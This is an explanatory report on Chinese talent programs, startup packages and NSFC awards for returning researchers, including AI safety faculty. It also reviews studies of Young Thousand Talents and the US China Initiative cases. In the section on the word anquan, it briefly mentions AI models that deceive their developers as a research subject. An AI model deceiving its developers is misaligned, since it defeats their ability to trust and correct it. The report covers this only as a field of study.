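# Talent programs and startup packages for AI safety faculty returning to China

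## How Chinese universities recruit researchers from abroad

Chinese governments, from central ministries to individual cities, pay to bring researchers home from universities and companies abroad. Their talent programs select individual scientists and give them a title, money or both for working in a given place. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which the central government began in 2008. A returnee is a researcher of Chinese origin who trained or worked abroad and then took a post in China. The hiring university adds a startup package of salary, laboratory money, space, student places, computing and help with housing.

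Some returnees now work on AI safety, research on preventing harm from AI systems, including misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Fewer work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Most of the programs that recruit them are open on the same terms to researchers in other fields, such as chemists and civil engineers.

### One hire, from first contact to review

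Chinese universities have often known senior candidates for years before recruiting them. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) examines prominent scientists who moved back to China and finds that each had long dealings with Chinese institutions beforehand, often including a second appointment. The quantum physicist Duan Luming took a named professorship at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011 while he still held his chair at the University of Michigan. He advised students at Tsinghua but did not move there until 2018. Gao Huajian, who works on the mechanics of materials, joined Tsinghua in January 2024 after years of spending more than two months of each year in China. More than 20 of the doctoral students and postdocs he had trained abroad had already gone to China, so a well-connected professor overseas can also be a source of younger candidates.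 The paper covers scientists chosen for their fame, though, and a 32-year-old machine learning researcher is unlikely to have a history like Duan's.

Universities advertise to recruit younger researchers. Tianjin University's *与未来同行,在天大启航* ("Walking with the future, setting sail at Tianjin University") invited scholars to online briefings in early 2026, one timed for North America and the Asia-Pacific and another for Europe. Staff would present the university, explain how to apply for a national award and take questions. Dalian University of Technology (2026) also offers one-to-one coaching on the application.

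The award is usually the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), which the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) runs for early-career researchers. Under NSFC's 2026 guide for applicants, *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南*, the candidate signs either an employment contract or a letter of intent with a host institution. The host is the university or institute that nominates the candidate, employs them if they win, and receives the grant. With a letter of intent, the university can make part of its offer depend on the result, and the candidate can keep the foreign job in the meantime, because NSFC asks for a resignation only after it has announced the funding.

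To be nominated, the candidate then fills in the forms online and sends them to the host, which checks them and submits them to NSFC. Researchers without a host cannot apply. NSFC looks for results that fellow specialists recognise and for the potential to lead a field. Winners receive 1 to 3 million yuan over three years and must work full-time in China for at least that long.

The host university then adds its own money, and the city may add more. The returnee starts as a principal investigator, who runs a research group, holds its grants and chooses its topics.

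The last stage is the tenure review. A college of Shanghai Jiao Tong University that recruits through the fund offers winners a post as tenure-track associate professor, which means a fixed term with a decision at the end. The term is commonly about six years at Chinese research universities, where academics call the rule *fei sheng ji zou*, "up or out". The national grant runs out well before then. To stay, a returnee has to win further grants and publish in whatever the reviewers value, which matters for anyone whose subject is new or unusual. Dalian instead advertises a full professorship with a place on the state payroll.

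### Who pays, and why the host wants the title

The central government pays the national award, while the university pays the salary and usually a matching grant proportional to the award. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Call for Applications 2026 NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund Program (Overseas)* (2026) promises at least one yuan of university money for each yuan from the central government, so a national award of 2 million yuan becomes 4 million or more. Dalian's branch campus in Panjin instead matches the housing allowance and research money that the main university gives, doubling both. Since these universities are public, a good part of their share also comes indirectly from the government.

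Cities pay for some of this recruitment directly. Shanghai's Pujiang program for returnees gives 300,000 yuan to each winner who does research in science or technology at a university or institute in the city, according to *关于发布2026年度上海市白玉兰人才计划浦江项目申请指南的通知* (2026), the notice that opened this year's round. Another Shanghai scheme, the Eastern Talent Plan, funds only people who do not already hold a title from a national talent program.

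A university could hire the same person without a talent-program title, but it wants the title too, partly because it comes with national money. The title also remains valuable to the university after the money is spent. The Shanghai Jiao Tong college, which works on low-carbon technology, tells applicants that it has hired 26 full-time faculty since its founding, that they have won more than 40 places in talent programs, six of them national, and that its "coverage rate" of talent programs is 87%. By advertising this figure to applicants, the college evidently treats titles as a measure of its own standing. NSFC lets a person hold only one national award of a given rank, so a university that wants more of them has to find more people, which helps explain the briefings and coaching.

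These examples come from science and engineering generally. A college of carbon researchers is weak evidence about any particular AI department, but both fall under the same national rules, and host universities have the same reason to want talent program winners in either field.

### What the calls name as fields

None of the 2026 calls from NSFC and Shanghai lists AI safety among its main fields. NSFC asks for "mainly" natural sciences and engineering, without naming narrower fields. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于开展2026年上海市东方英才计划拔尖、青年项目科技平台申报评审工作的通知* (2026), a call under the Eastern Talent Plan, covers basic research, biomedicine and "future industries", with cell and gene therapy as a priority. A companion call for future industries, the Commission's *关于开展2026年上海市东方英才计划拔尖、青年项目综合平台（未来产业赛道）申报评审工作的通知* (2026), limits these to quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces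 and controlled nuclear fusion. The Pujiang program has a class for urgently needed specialists in fields the city sets each year, which could include AI safety. Among hosts, SRIAS (2026), an institute for autonomous systems at Tongji University in Shanghai, is closer to the subject than most, but it describes its work as robotics, self-driving vehicles and drones.

These examples cover only one national fund and one city, and another province may well name AI safety explicitly. Still, safety researchers usually seem to win funding by applying as computer scientists, on the strength of their computer science record. NSFC then lets winners choose their own research direction, so they can work on safety, though the award does not encourage it.

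### Why hiring faculty matters more in China

In the United States and Britain, much early AI safety work came from small nonprofits funded by a few donors. China has very few such nonprofits, and universities do most of the safety research instead. The podcast host Nathan Labenz spent two weeks there in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes a nonprofit sector with a heavier approval process, a narrower range of permitted activity and donors who prefer conventional causes. The people he met were career academics who had gone from a doctorate to a postdoc to a first professorship. One widely published safety professor was surprised to learn from him that Americans compare their estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe over lunch.

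Labenz's account is one visitor's impression, but a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, supports it. In July 2026 Concordia identified 28 key research groups in Chinese AI safety, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, had co-authored about one paper in ten. The same article cites the writer Nick Corvino's view that independent safety researchers have "basically no money", though nobody has published figures that show how much they receive. Foreign money is hard to use because the law requires a foreign nonprofit either to register an office in China or to run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, with the funds passing through the partner's bank account.

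Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some affiliation with government, according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*. Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical advances, but IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* also credits it with relevant safety work, including a widely used platform for testing models. In 2024, the city governments of Shanghai and Beijing each set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, though there had been no further news of the Shanghai laboratory by the end of that year. In February 2025, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network rather than a single new body, as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025)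 treats the association as a sign that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk had become more concrete.

A person in China who wants to spend a career on alignment usually needs a university post, a place in a state-backed lab or a job at a company. The university post gives the most control over the research topic, and it also lets a professor influence what other people research. Dalian offers a new professor nine staff positions and four doctoral places, and the people who fill them will work largely on topics the professor chooses. Faculty hiring therefore helps explain who works on AI safety in China and why.

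Besides hiring from abroad, Chinese universities appoint people with Chinese doctorates, and professors they already employ can move into AI safety research.

### One word for safety and security

AI safety faculty in China are harder to count because technical Chinese has long used one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system may do to the world around it, while security concerns harm that hostile actors may do to the system. A car whose cameras misjudge the road because its software is not good enough has a safety problem. An attacker who slips a malicious update into the same car creates a security problem, which may then become a safety problem as well. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security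 Institute to mark a change of mission, but the usual Chinese translations of both names use *anquan*.

Zhao, of Wuhan University, argues that Chinese engineers understand the difference between safety and security. But the difference is hard to record in titles, keywords and indexes, so readers must work it out from context each time. Zhao wants writers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Laws and standards have fixed the old usage, as Zhao concedes, so the counts must be based on it.

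Official usage of the word is broader still. China's doctrine of "comprehensive national security" also uses *anquan*, and Decoding China's *Security* describes the doctrine as covering politics, the economy and culture, with the protection of Party rule as its main aim. A Chinese standard for generative AI, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists more than 30 safety risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and a chatbot's answers about China's political system. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, translates the word as "safety/security".

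*Anquan* means more than censorship. Labenz tested in conversation whether it was just a polite word for it and came away thinking it was not. Companies felt that content rules were more or less manageable, but they talked constantly about AI agents that act on their own and whether people could control them.

The Chinese term *rengong zhineng anquan* means both "AI safety" and "AI security", which can greatly distort a count of faculty. Suppose a department lists four professors under the term. One designs stickers that fool a camera, one stops thieves from copying a model, one filters forbidden text and one studies whether models deceive their developers. Counting by label would give four AI safety professors, though only the last is an alignment researcher. A translator may also call that professor's group a "security" laboratory, and an English search for "AI safety" would then miss it.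 Zhao's own school has *anquan* in its Chinese name but neither "safety" nor "security" in its English one. The only reliable way to count these researchers is to read what they have published.

### Brought or adopted

When a returnee runs an alignment group, recruitment may have brought that research to China, or it may have brought a good computer scientist who took up alignment later. A returnee *brought* an alignment agenda if the work began before the hire, and *adopted* one if it began afterwards. An agenda is a sustained line of alignment research, shown by several papers or a stated program. One paper is not enough, because it may be a student's side project.

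A hire is best dated from the start of full-time work in China. Duan had a Tsinghua title for seven years before he moved, and an AI researcher with similar posts in two countries could start a project in either one. Publication also lags behind research, so a paper that appears a few months after arrival probably came from work at the old job. The date of the first draft and the affiliations on it are better guides to where the work was done than the conference year.

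The test is biased towards "adopted". A researcher may think about alignment for years abroad, lack the freedom to work on it, and publish on it only after getting their own laboratory. 80,000 Hours gives senior researchers similar advice, saying they can join any well-resourced lab and try to start a safety project there. Because the test goes by dates, it would count such a researcher as having adopted the agenda after being hired, even though they formed the intention abroad.

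The dates also don't show why a researcher took up alignment after returning. The new agenda may owe something to the post's freedom and money, a persuasive student, a company partner, or the arrival of powerful chatbots, which drew people into alignment everywhere. Whether someone started alignment work before or after the move is more informative for recent hires. In 2012 hardly any university in the world had an alignment group, so a researcher returning that year had almost no alignment experience to bring. A researcher who left an American AI lab in 2024 had ample opportunity to start there, so if that person took up alignment only in China, something after the move probably contributed.

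## 2008 to 2017: the Thousand Talents Plan and its program for young scientists

By the 2000s many of China's best science students were earning their doctorates abroad and staying there. The biologist Shi Yigong, an early advocate of the Thousand Talents Plan, said its goal was to "counter decades of brain drain of scientists from China" (quoted in Ash, Cai and colleagues, *Bootstrapping Science*, 2022). The government had already tried to do this. The Chinese Academy of Sciences began its Hundred Talent Program for scientists under 45 in 1994, according to *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019). Other policies paid scholars living abroad to make short visits or encouraged them to help China from overseas. None of these efforts had brought established professors home in large numbers.

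The government set out the new plan in 2008 in *海外高层次人才引进暂行办法* ("Interim Measures for Recruiting High-Level Talent from Overseas"). The plan aimed to bring in about 2,000 people over five to ten years to work in universities, laboratories, state-owned companies, state banks and high-tech business parks. Candidates normally needed a foreign doctorate and could be no older than 55. Academics also had to hold the equivalent of a full professorship at a well-known foreign institution, so the plan targeted people who had already succeeded abroad and had a lot to give up.

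The Communist Party ran the plan through its Organization Department, which manages senior appointments across the Party and the state. The department housed the plan's office and co-led a working group with the ministry for human resources. At least 16 other bodies belonged to the group, among them the science and education ministries, the central bank, the police ministry and the Party's United Front Work Department, which handles relations with groups outside the Party, including Chinese people overseas. The group was this large because a professor moving from California needs a visa, a school place, a tax ruling and a job for a spouse, and no single ministry can provide them all.

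Host institutions did the recruiting. A university found a candidate, reached a provisional agreement and applied to the ministry responsible, which convened experts to review the case. The plan's office then consulted other departments, the working group decided, and the university and the scientist signed a contract. The university had to provide the post and the working conditions. Candidates could also nominate themselves, and the office handled those cases one by one. The office also kept a database of scientists overseas and organised trips to China for them, so it was in touch with some candidates well before they applied.

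### Full-time and part-time members

Full-time members received a one-off payment of 1 million yuan from the central government. *主要人才项目简介* ("Introduction to the Main Talent Programs"), a guide for recruits in Shenzhen archived in January 2018, lists their other benefits. Members who were Chinese citizens could register as residents of any city, and registration normally determines access to local schools and services. The host found the member's spouse a job or paid an allowance instead. For five years, members could deduct payments for housing, meals, moving, family visits and children's schooling from their taxable income. The 2008 rules required full-time members to spend only six months a year in China, but by the time of the Shenzhen guide the requirement was nine months.

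The separate rules for part-time members, *“千人计划”短期项目实施细则*, let a scientist join by working in China for two months a year over at least three years. The central government paid these members 500,000 yuan, half the full-time subsidy, for as little as six months' work in total. A full-time member on the later terms had to work at least 27 months. A part-time member who later moved to China permanently received another 500,000 yuan.

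The part-time option removed the main obstacle to recruiting senior people. A professor could join while keeping a chair and laboratory in the United States and without taking teenage children out of an American school. Officially, the option supplemented the full-time track, but Ash and colleagues note that senior members usually held part-time posts. Full-time members who could not keep to their agreement could switch to part-time with the consent of the host and the plan's office. As a result, a plan meant to reverse the brain drain often brought scientists back for only part of the year.

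Hannas and colleagues think this arrangement suited China well, because a scientist who stays abroad keeps working at the frontier and can pass on what they learn. That is plausible for techniques and contacts, but the arrangement works less well for building a research group, since someone who is away ten months of the year can hardly supervise students day to day. The scientist also had two employers. The contract had to settle who owned the results of the work in China, but the Chinese rules did not require the foreign university to agree to the arrangement or even know about it. US prosecutors later pursued cases arising from this gap.

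### The branch for young scientists

Young Thousand Talents, whose first cohort dates from 2011, accepted only scientists and engineers aged 40 or under who would move to China full-time. Its rules, *青年海外高层次人才引进工作细则*, also required a doctorate from a well-known foreign university, at least three years of research experience abroad, and a formal teaching or research post abroad at the time of application. A post in the research arm of a well-known company also counted. Reviewers could make exceptions for new doctoral graduates with outstanding results.

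Only universities and research institutes could apply on a candidate's behalf. Experts reviewed the written applications, interviewed candidates, and then published a list of names so that anyone could object. They also set each research grant at 1 to 3 million yuan, based on the field and the candidate's ability. Each recipient also received a separate personal payment of 500,000 yuan, about $75,000 at the time. Hosts followed the senior plan's terms for everything else, including housing and family support. The program's successor still offers the same range of research grants under NSFC's 2026 guide.

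The rules encouraged hosts to place new recruits in teams led by a member of one of China's national academies or by a senior Thousand Talents recruit. This might not have appealed to people who had just spent years as postdocs in someone else's laboratory. But many recruits started publishing as heads of their own groups, as the studies below show.

Ash and colleagues compiled the program's numbers from official lists, then searched recruits' web pages and CVs to see who had taken up the post.

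| Year | Applicants | Selected | Share selected | Took up the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,035 | 152 | 15% | 134 |
| 2012 | 1,609 | 399 | 25% | 315 |
| 2013 | 2,376 | 581 | 24% | 498 |
| 2015 | 2,241 | 664 | 30% | 558 |
| 2016 | 2,325 | 565 | 24% | 496 |
| 2017 | 6,604 | 1,228 | 19% | 1,083 |

About one in seven winners did not take up the post. Applications nearly tripled in 2017, the last year for which the government published a full list before the program disappeared from public view. By then the whole plan, including both its senior and junior programs, had recruited more than 7,600 people, nearly four times the original target.

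Despite the rule about foreign doctorates, 39% of these recruits had earned their doctorates in China and then gone overseas as postdocs. By the time of the Shenzhen guide, the conditions no longer specified where the doctorate had to come from. Of the recruits, 34% had American doctorates, and about 60% had done postdoctoral work in the United States. The largest employer was the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose institutes hired 503 of them.

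### Provinces and cities copy the plan

Local governments soon had their own versions. Jiangsu, a rich province north of Shanghai, announced in 2008 that it would attract 100,000 professionals from overseas by 2012, according to Beijing Review (2011). Its program paid at least 1 million yuan for each recruit or team. Shanghai paid at least as much, half as a living allowance and half as performance pay, and its list included a film director and a pianist. *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, from Stanford University's centre for research on China's economy (SCCEI), counts more than 200 talent programs in all.

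Fujian's 2010 provincial version of the plan, for example, paid 2 million yuan to each recruit from overseas, twice what the central government gave a full-time Thousand Talents member, and 1 million yuan to each recruit from elsewhere in China. The province treated the money as a prize, so it was free of income tax. Fujian set aside 200 million yuan a year for these prizes, enough for 100 overseas recruits. Recruits who did not own a home could also live rent-free for five years in at least 120 square metres, or take an equivalent allowance. For three years, the local government refunded its share of recruits' income tax.

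Local governments could also add money to a national award. Under the rates in the Shenzhen guide, a Young Thousand Talents winner who joined an institution in Shenzhen's Longgang district in 2017 would have received 500,000 yuan from the central government and 250,000 from Guangdong province. The city automatically placed such winners in the second tier of its own Peacock Plan, worth 2 million yuan, and the district added half that amount over five years. This personal money totaled 3.75 million yuan, less than a seventh of it from the central government. Guangdong also added to the separate research grant.

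A recruit could get much of this without winning the national award. Shenzhen paid 1.6 million yuan to anyone under 40 who had recently earned a doctorate at one of the top 150 foreign universities and signed a contract for at least three years. By 2017, at least in Shenzhen, the national title therefore added less money than one might expect from its fame. This makes the program hard to evaluate, because many returnees who did not win it also received public money to return.

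### Who accepted, and what they published afterwards

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published the best-known evaluation in *Science* in January 2023. They studied the first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, using one comparison to examine who accepted the offer and another to examine what happened to those who did.

They first compared 73 scientists who had turned down the award and stayed overseas with 339 who had accepted it. Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* (2023) and Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* both give the figure of 339. (SCCEI has 399, probably a slip.) Before the offer, the decliners had published 2.93 papers a year and the accepters 2.39. The gap in their jobs was much wider, with 89% of the decliners holding faculty posts overseas, against 14%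 of the accepters. The decliners also had research grants worth about $30,400 a year, against $4,400 for the accepters.

Shi and his colleagues also ranked both groups against research-active early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. The accepters ranked in about the top 15% for productivity and the decliners in about the top 10%. More than half the accepters had doctorates from one of the world's top 100 programs. The two groups differed mostly in whether they already had a laboratory. Wang told Times Higher Education that the program appealed much less to researchers who could get money for their own group abroad than to those with "the capability but not the funding".

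The second comparison looks at output after the move and excludes the 73 decliners. It pairs returnees with similar scientists who had stayed at universities abroad. According to HKU (2023), Wang's university, the scientists in each pair had earned doctorates in the same field, at the same institution and at about the same time, and had similar early records of papers and citations. The output of the scientist who stayed is meant to show roughly what the returnee would have produced without the program.

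After returning, the program's recruits published 27% more papers than their matched peers, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They had slightly fewer papers as first author, the place that usually goes to whoever did most of the work, but 144% more as last author, which in most sciences marks the head of the laboratory. Their peers abroad were more likely to still be working in someone else's group.

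Funding and team size account for most of the returnees' lead. Returnees published about 2.4 times as many last-author papers as their peers, but 1.4 times as many when the comparison was limited to peers with similar funding and team size, a drop of roughly 70% in the extra papers. Their lead in total publications almost disappeared. The gains were largest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs equipment and large teams. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) quotes the researchers as crediting "access to greater funding and larger research teams".

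This last result is consistent with the program having had an effect, because the grant and the students were what the program offered. Adjusting for them shows how it worked. The result also suggests that a similar grant in Boston or Zurich might have done much the same for the same person. Wang reads it partly as a criticism of American and European funding, which leaves many capable scientists in their thirties without their own research group.

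### How far to trust the comparison

Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can see in a publication record. The program's experts also interviewed the candidates and chose the ones who seemed likely to become leaders in their field. If the experts were any good at this, the winners would have outperformed peers with identical records even without the money, and the study overstates the program's effect. However, most recruits had no faculty job when the offer came, and if their matched peers had better prospects abroad, the comparison was also biased against the program.

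A cleaner test would compare candidates who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. More than 12,000 applicants failed between 2011 and 2017, so there were plenty of near misses, but the government never published their names.

I would worry more about who is missing from the sample.

According to Times Higher Education, the 339 who accepted went on to do at least five years of research in China. Ash and colleagues count 449 recruits who took up posts in 2011 and 2012 alone, so the study left out many of them. If those who gave up early were left out, the average for everyone who returned was probably lower.

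The head of a laboratory is normally an author on whatever the students publish, so promoting a postdoc to run a group of ten raises that person's paper count even if nobody in the group works any better. The 144% figure is good evidence that recruits became principal investigators, but much weaker evidence that they did better science or that China got more research per yuan.

Other studies of the program found less favorable results. Ash and colleagues compared recruits with similar scholars who had met the program's criteria but not won the award. In their preliminary draft, recruits' output fell during the first three years and then recovered, leaving no net change over six years. The early dip is unsurprising, since a new professor has to find students and set up a laboratory. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2022 thesis by Ji Young Hwang that found a 30% decline after return. The length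 of the follow-up may explain part of the disagreement, because a study that mostly covers the first few years will miss the recovery.

Ash and colleagues found better results for scholars already in the department, who eventually published about 0.6 more papers each. The extra papers appeared in good journals but not in the top tenth. These scholars did not report more grants, and the gain came mainly where the recruit had a foreign doctorate, so the researchers think that ideas spread from the recruits to their colleagues.

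The award is best judged by comparing winners with people who moved to China without it. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, found that winners published about 0.9 more papers a year than matched returnees who had no title, and received 18% more citations. The gap in papers was small at first and reached about three a year by the sixth year. It was also smaller for later cohorts. Huang and colleagues suggest that local programs had begun to offer similar packages to people without the award, as Shenzhen did, though they also had fewer years of data on the later recruits. They could match only about a third of the 1,563 winners in their data to a returnee without the title, so the result may not hold for the strongest winners.

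### What carries over to AI

All of these studies cover the sciences in general, and none reports results for AI safety faculty. Hardly anyone in the early cohorts could have worked on alignment before the award. The findings on the effects of funding may still apply to AI safety faculty, but they are mixed. Huang and colleagues find that winners in computer science, biology and chemistry were among those who gained most, while mathematicians gained less. Alignment researchers who train and test models need more students and computing than those who prove theorems, so a startup package should help them more.

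Money can affect who comes even in mathematics, where it does little for output. In *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (2020), Jia and Fleisher studied hiring by top Chinese mathematics departments. At the C9, a group of nine elite universities, the share of new hires with doctorates from the top 50 overseas departments rose nearly fourfold after the program began.

AI differs from chemistry in what a researcher gives up by returning. The typical recruit in the Shi study was a postdoc with little money and no laboratory. A good machine learning researcher of the same age could often join a company instead, with higher pay and far more computing than a university could offer. A one-off payment of $75,000 is less attractive to such a researcher, though the study cannot show how much less, because its matched peers had all stayed in universities. Its finding about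 decliners, that people who already have the means to do their own research are hard to move, probably does apply to AI, where some of those people work at companies.

A returnee who wants to take up alignment after arriving also risks a weaker publication record. Huang and colleagues found that scientists who changed their research direction after a move were slightly less likely to publish more than the median over the next five years, and much less likely to be cited more than the median. They attribute this to scientists losing their standing in the old field and needing time to earn it in the new one. Some may have switched because their old work was going badly, so the change of topic need not be the cause. Still, a young professor with a tenure review about six years away has reason to keep publishing on the subject that won the award.

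## 2018 to 2022: US investigations and their effect on recruitment

In 2018 US agencies began to treat Chinese talent programs as a threat. They had known about the Thousand Talents Plan for years because Chinese universities advertised it openly. They worried most about its part-time members, whose American universities sometimes did not know about their posts in China. Over the next four years the agencies questioned hundreds of scientists and prosecuted about two dozen academics, and China removed information about its programs from the public web.

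### What the agencies objected to

CSET notes that joining a talent program was not in itself a crime. Professors got into trouble for hiding the second job from their university or from the agencies that funded their research. Those agencies ask applicants to list all their current and pending support. Officials testified at the trial of a Kansas chemist (described below) that they use the list to judge whether an applicant has time for the project and whether someone else is already funding it. A professor who leaves out a laboratory in China may have promised the same months to two employers or been paid twice for the same experiments.

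The agencies also objected to the contracts' terms. In November 2019 a Senate subcommittee led by Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Tom Carper published *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, which described contracts that Thousand Talents members had signed. Some gave the Chinese institution the rights to anything the member invented during the contract, and some barred the member from discussing the work or the job. A scientist could not obey such a secrecy clause and also fill in an American disclosure form truthfully. The senators also described "shadow labs" in China that reproduced a member's American research.

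The subcommittee also blamed American institutions. The FBI had been slow to warn universities, and each funding agency had its own disclosure rules for applicants. So some of the scientists whom investigators later questioned had filled in their forms when hardly anyone checked them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, reached far more scientists than the prosecutors did. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. NIH then contacted universities about particular scientists, and the universities investigated them. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the publicly known cases covered 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% involved money or activities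 in China. Few led to criminal charges, but a university that depends on NIH grants has good reason to dismiss a professor NIH distrusts, and can do so without a conviction. Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science* in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists under NIH scrutiny had lost their jobs.

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. It also used the program to charge academics with hiding Chinese positions and money, mostly under fraud and false-statement laws.

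In May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which denied student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any institution that supported "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. It exempted undergraduates. By that September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The order gave professors already working in the US little reason to leave. Its effect on recruitment comes later, because fewer Chinese researchers will earn American doctorates, so Chinese universities will have fewer of them to recruit.

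### Charles Lieber and Franklin Tao

Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, was the best-known scientist charged under the China Initiative. FBI agents arrested him in January 2020. Schleunes reports in *Prominent Harvard Chemist Arrested For Concealing Ties to China* that prosecutors said he had been a "Strategic Scientist" at Wuhan University of Technology since 2011 without Harvard's knowledge. He then signed a Thousand Talents contract. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*, the Wuhan university agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. The central government paid part-time members 500,000 yuan, or about $75,000, so nearly all the money on offer came through the host university.

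A jury convicted Harvard professor Charles Lieber on all six counts in December 2021. JURIST's *Federal jury convicts Harvard professor of concealing ties to Chinese university* (2021) lists two counts of making false statements to federal authorities, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a foreign bank account. The tax and bank counts gave prosecutors a stronger case than they had against most academics, because those counts did not depend on how anyone understood a grant form.

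Lieber had incurable blood cancer when a judge sentenced him in April 2023. He served two days in prison and six months under house arrest, according to *Harvard scientist convicted of lying about China ties rebuilds brain-tech lab* (McGreevy, 2026). Two years later he moved to China. *Charles M. Lieber Joins Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School (SIGS)* (Tsinghua SIGS, 2025) announced him as a full-time professor with the university's highest faculty honour. He also runs a state-funded laboratory for brain-computer interfaces in Shenzhen. The city pays the whole budget of the academy behind the laboratory, about $153 million in 2026 (Reuters, 2026).

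The conviction probably hurt his prospects at home, but it may not be the main reason he went. John Donoghue, a neuroscientist at Brown University, told Reuters that research on monkeys is essential in this field and hard to fund and license in the United States. He called the kind of support available in China "very attractive".

Prosecutors had a weaker case against Feng "Franklin" Tao, a tenured chemist at the University of Kansas. According to the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Feng Tao* (2024), the case began when a visiting scholar, angry about an authorship dispute, demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent in an anonymous tip and then impersonated other people to make further accusations, but the FBI found no espionage.

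Tao was arranging a second job at Fuzhou University. In 2017 he applied through the university for the title of Changjiang Scholar, an award from China's education ministry, and won it. Fuzhou sent him drafts of a five-year, full-time contract that included a salary, laboratory space, equipment money and a home on campus. Tao asked a colleague elsewhere whether he could go part-time at Kansas, and asked a Kansas colleague the same thing while pretending that the offer came from Germany. He recruited students for a group in Fuzhou and had a Kansas postdoc collect equipment prices. In September 2018 he left the outside-work section of his annual university form blank, and from that December until his arrest in August 2019 he spent most of his time in China. Prosecutors produced no direct evidence that he and Fuzhou had finalised a contract.

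Prosecutors brought ten charges and dropped two before the trial in 2022. The jury acquitted Tao on four and convicted him on four. The trial judge then threw out the three wire fraud convictions because the government had not proved a scheme to cheat Kansas or the funding agencies out of money or property. The remaining conviction, for making a false statement, concerned the blank form.

In July 2024 the appeals court overturned the last conviction as well, by two votes to one. Under the law, a false statement is a crime only if it could influence a decision that a federal agency has to make. The agencies had received and funded Tao's proposals before he signed the form, and Kansas had sent them no new ones since. The majority concluded that there was no funding decision left for the false statement to affect. The dissenting judge thought it was enough that the agencies would want such information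 when awarding grants.

The majority wrote that Tao had concealed the relationship from his employer, and assumed for the purposes of the appeal that his form was false. If the University of Kansas had applied for another grant for him that autumn, leaving the same page blank might well have been a crime.

### The case for the investigations and the case against

The government's best argument was that American grants depend on researchers filling out forms honestly. Lieber and Tao both hid a relationship that their universities had a right to know about. Reviewers who knew about Tao's five-year, full-time contract in Fuzhou would have asked how much work he could still do at the University of Kansas.

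Some officials objected to the recruitment itself as well as the dishonesty. Dean Boyd, a spokesman for the US counterintelligence centre, told Reuters in 2023 that acquiring talent is "often just as good as acquiring the technology itself". Disclosure doesn't resolve that objection, which applies equally to a scientist who resigns and moves to China, something US officials accept is legal.

Critics objected that the campaign was meant to catch spies but had mostly caught people for paperwork violations. Inside Higher Ed pointed out that most of the academics charged, including Lieber, were not charged with espionage. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, most of those charged were of Chinese origin, and even failed prosecutions upended careers. The Justice Department charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute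 of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

A long investigation can ruin a researcher's laboratory even if it doesn't lead to a conviction. Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, had 15 people working on nine federal projects when agents arrested him in 2015, three years before the China Initiative began. The government dropped the case. Xi later told Chemistry World that he had one project and one person helping him.

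The ethnic makeup of the defendants is weak evidence of bias on its own, because the programs under investigation mainly recruited people of Chinese origin. The Tao case is more troubling because a false accusation of spying was enough to open an investigation, and prosecutors continued with other charges after the accusation collapsed.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no sign of bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. *Pandora's Box* quotes a later statement by Monica Bertagnolli, who became director of NIH in 2023, acknowledging that the government's actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. The disclosure rules remained in force, and Congress added to them in 2022.

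### China takes the names offline

China responded to the scrutiny with what CSET calls a gag order. A notice that circulated in autumn 2018 told institutions to arrange interviews with candidates by telephone or fax instead of email, and to leave the words "Thousand Talents Plan" out of written invitations. Official lists of winners disappeared from the web. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) could no longer establish the status of some Chinese programs.

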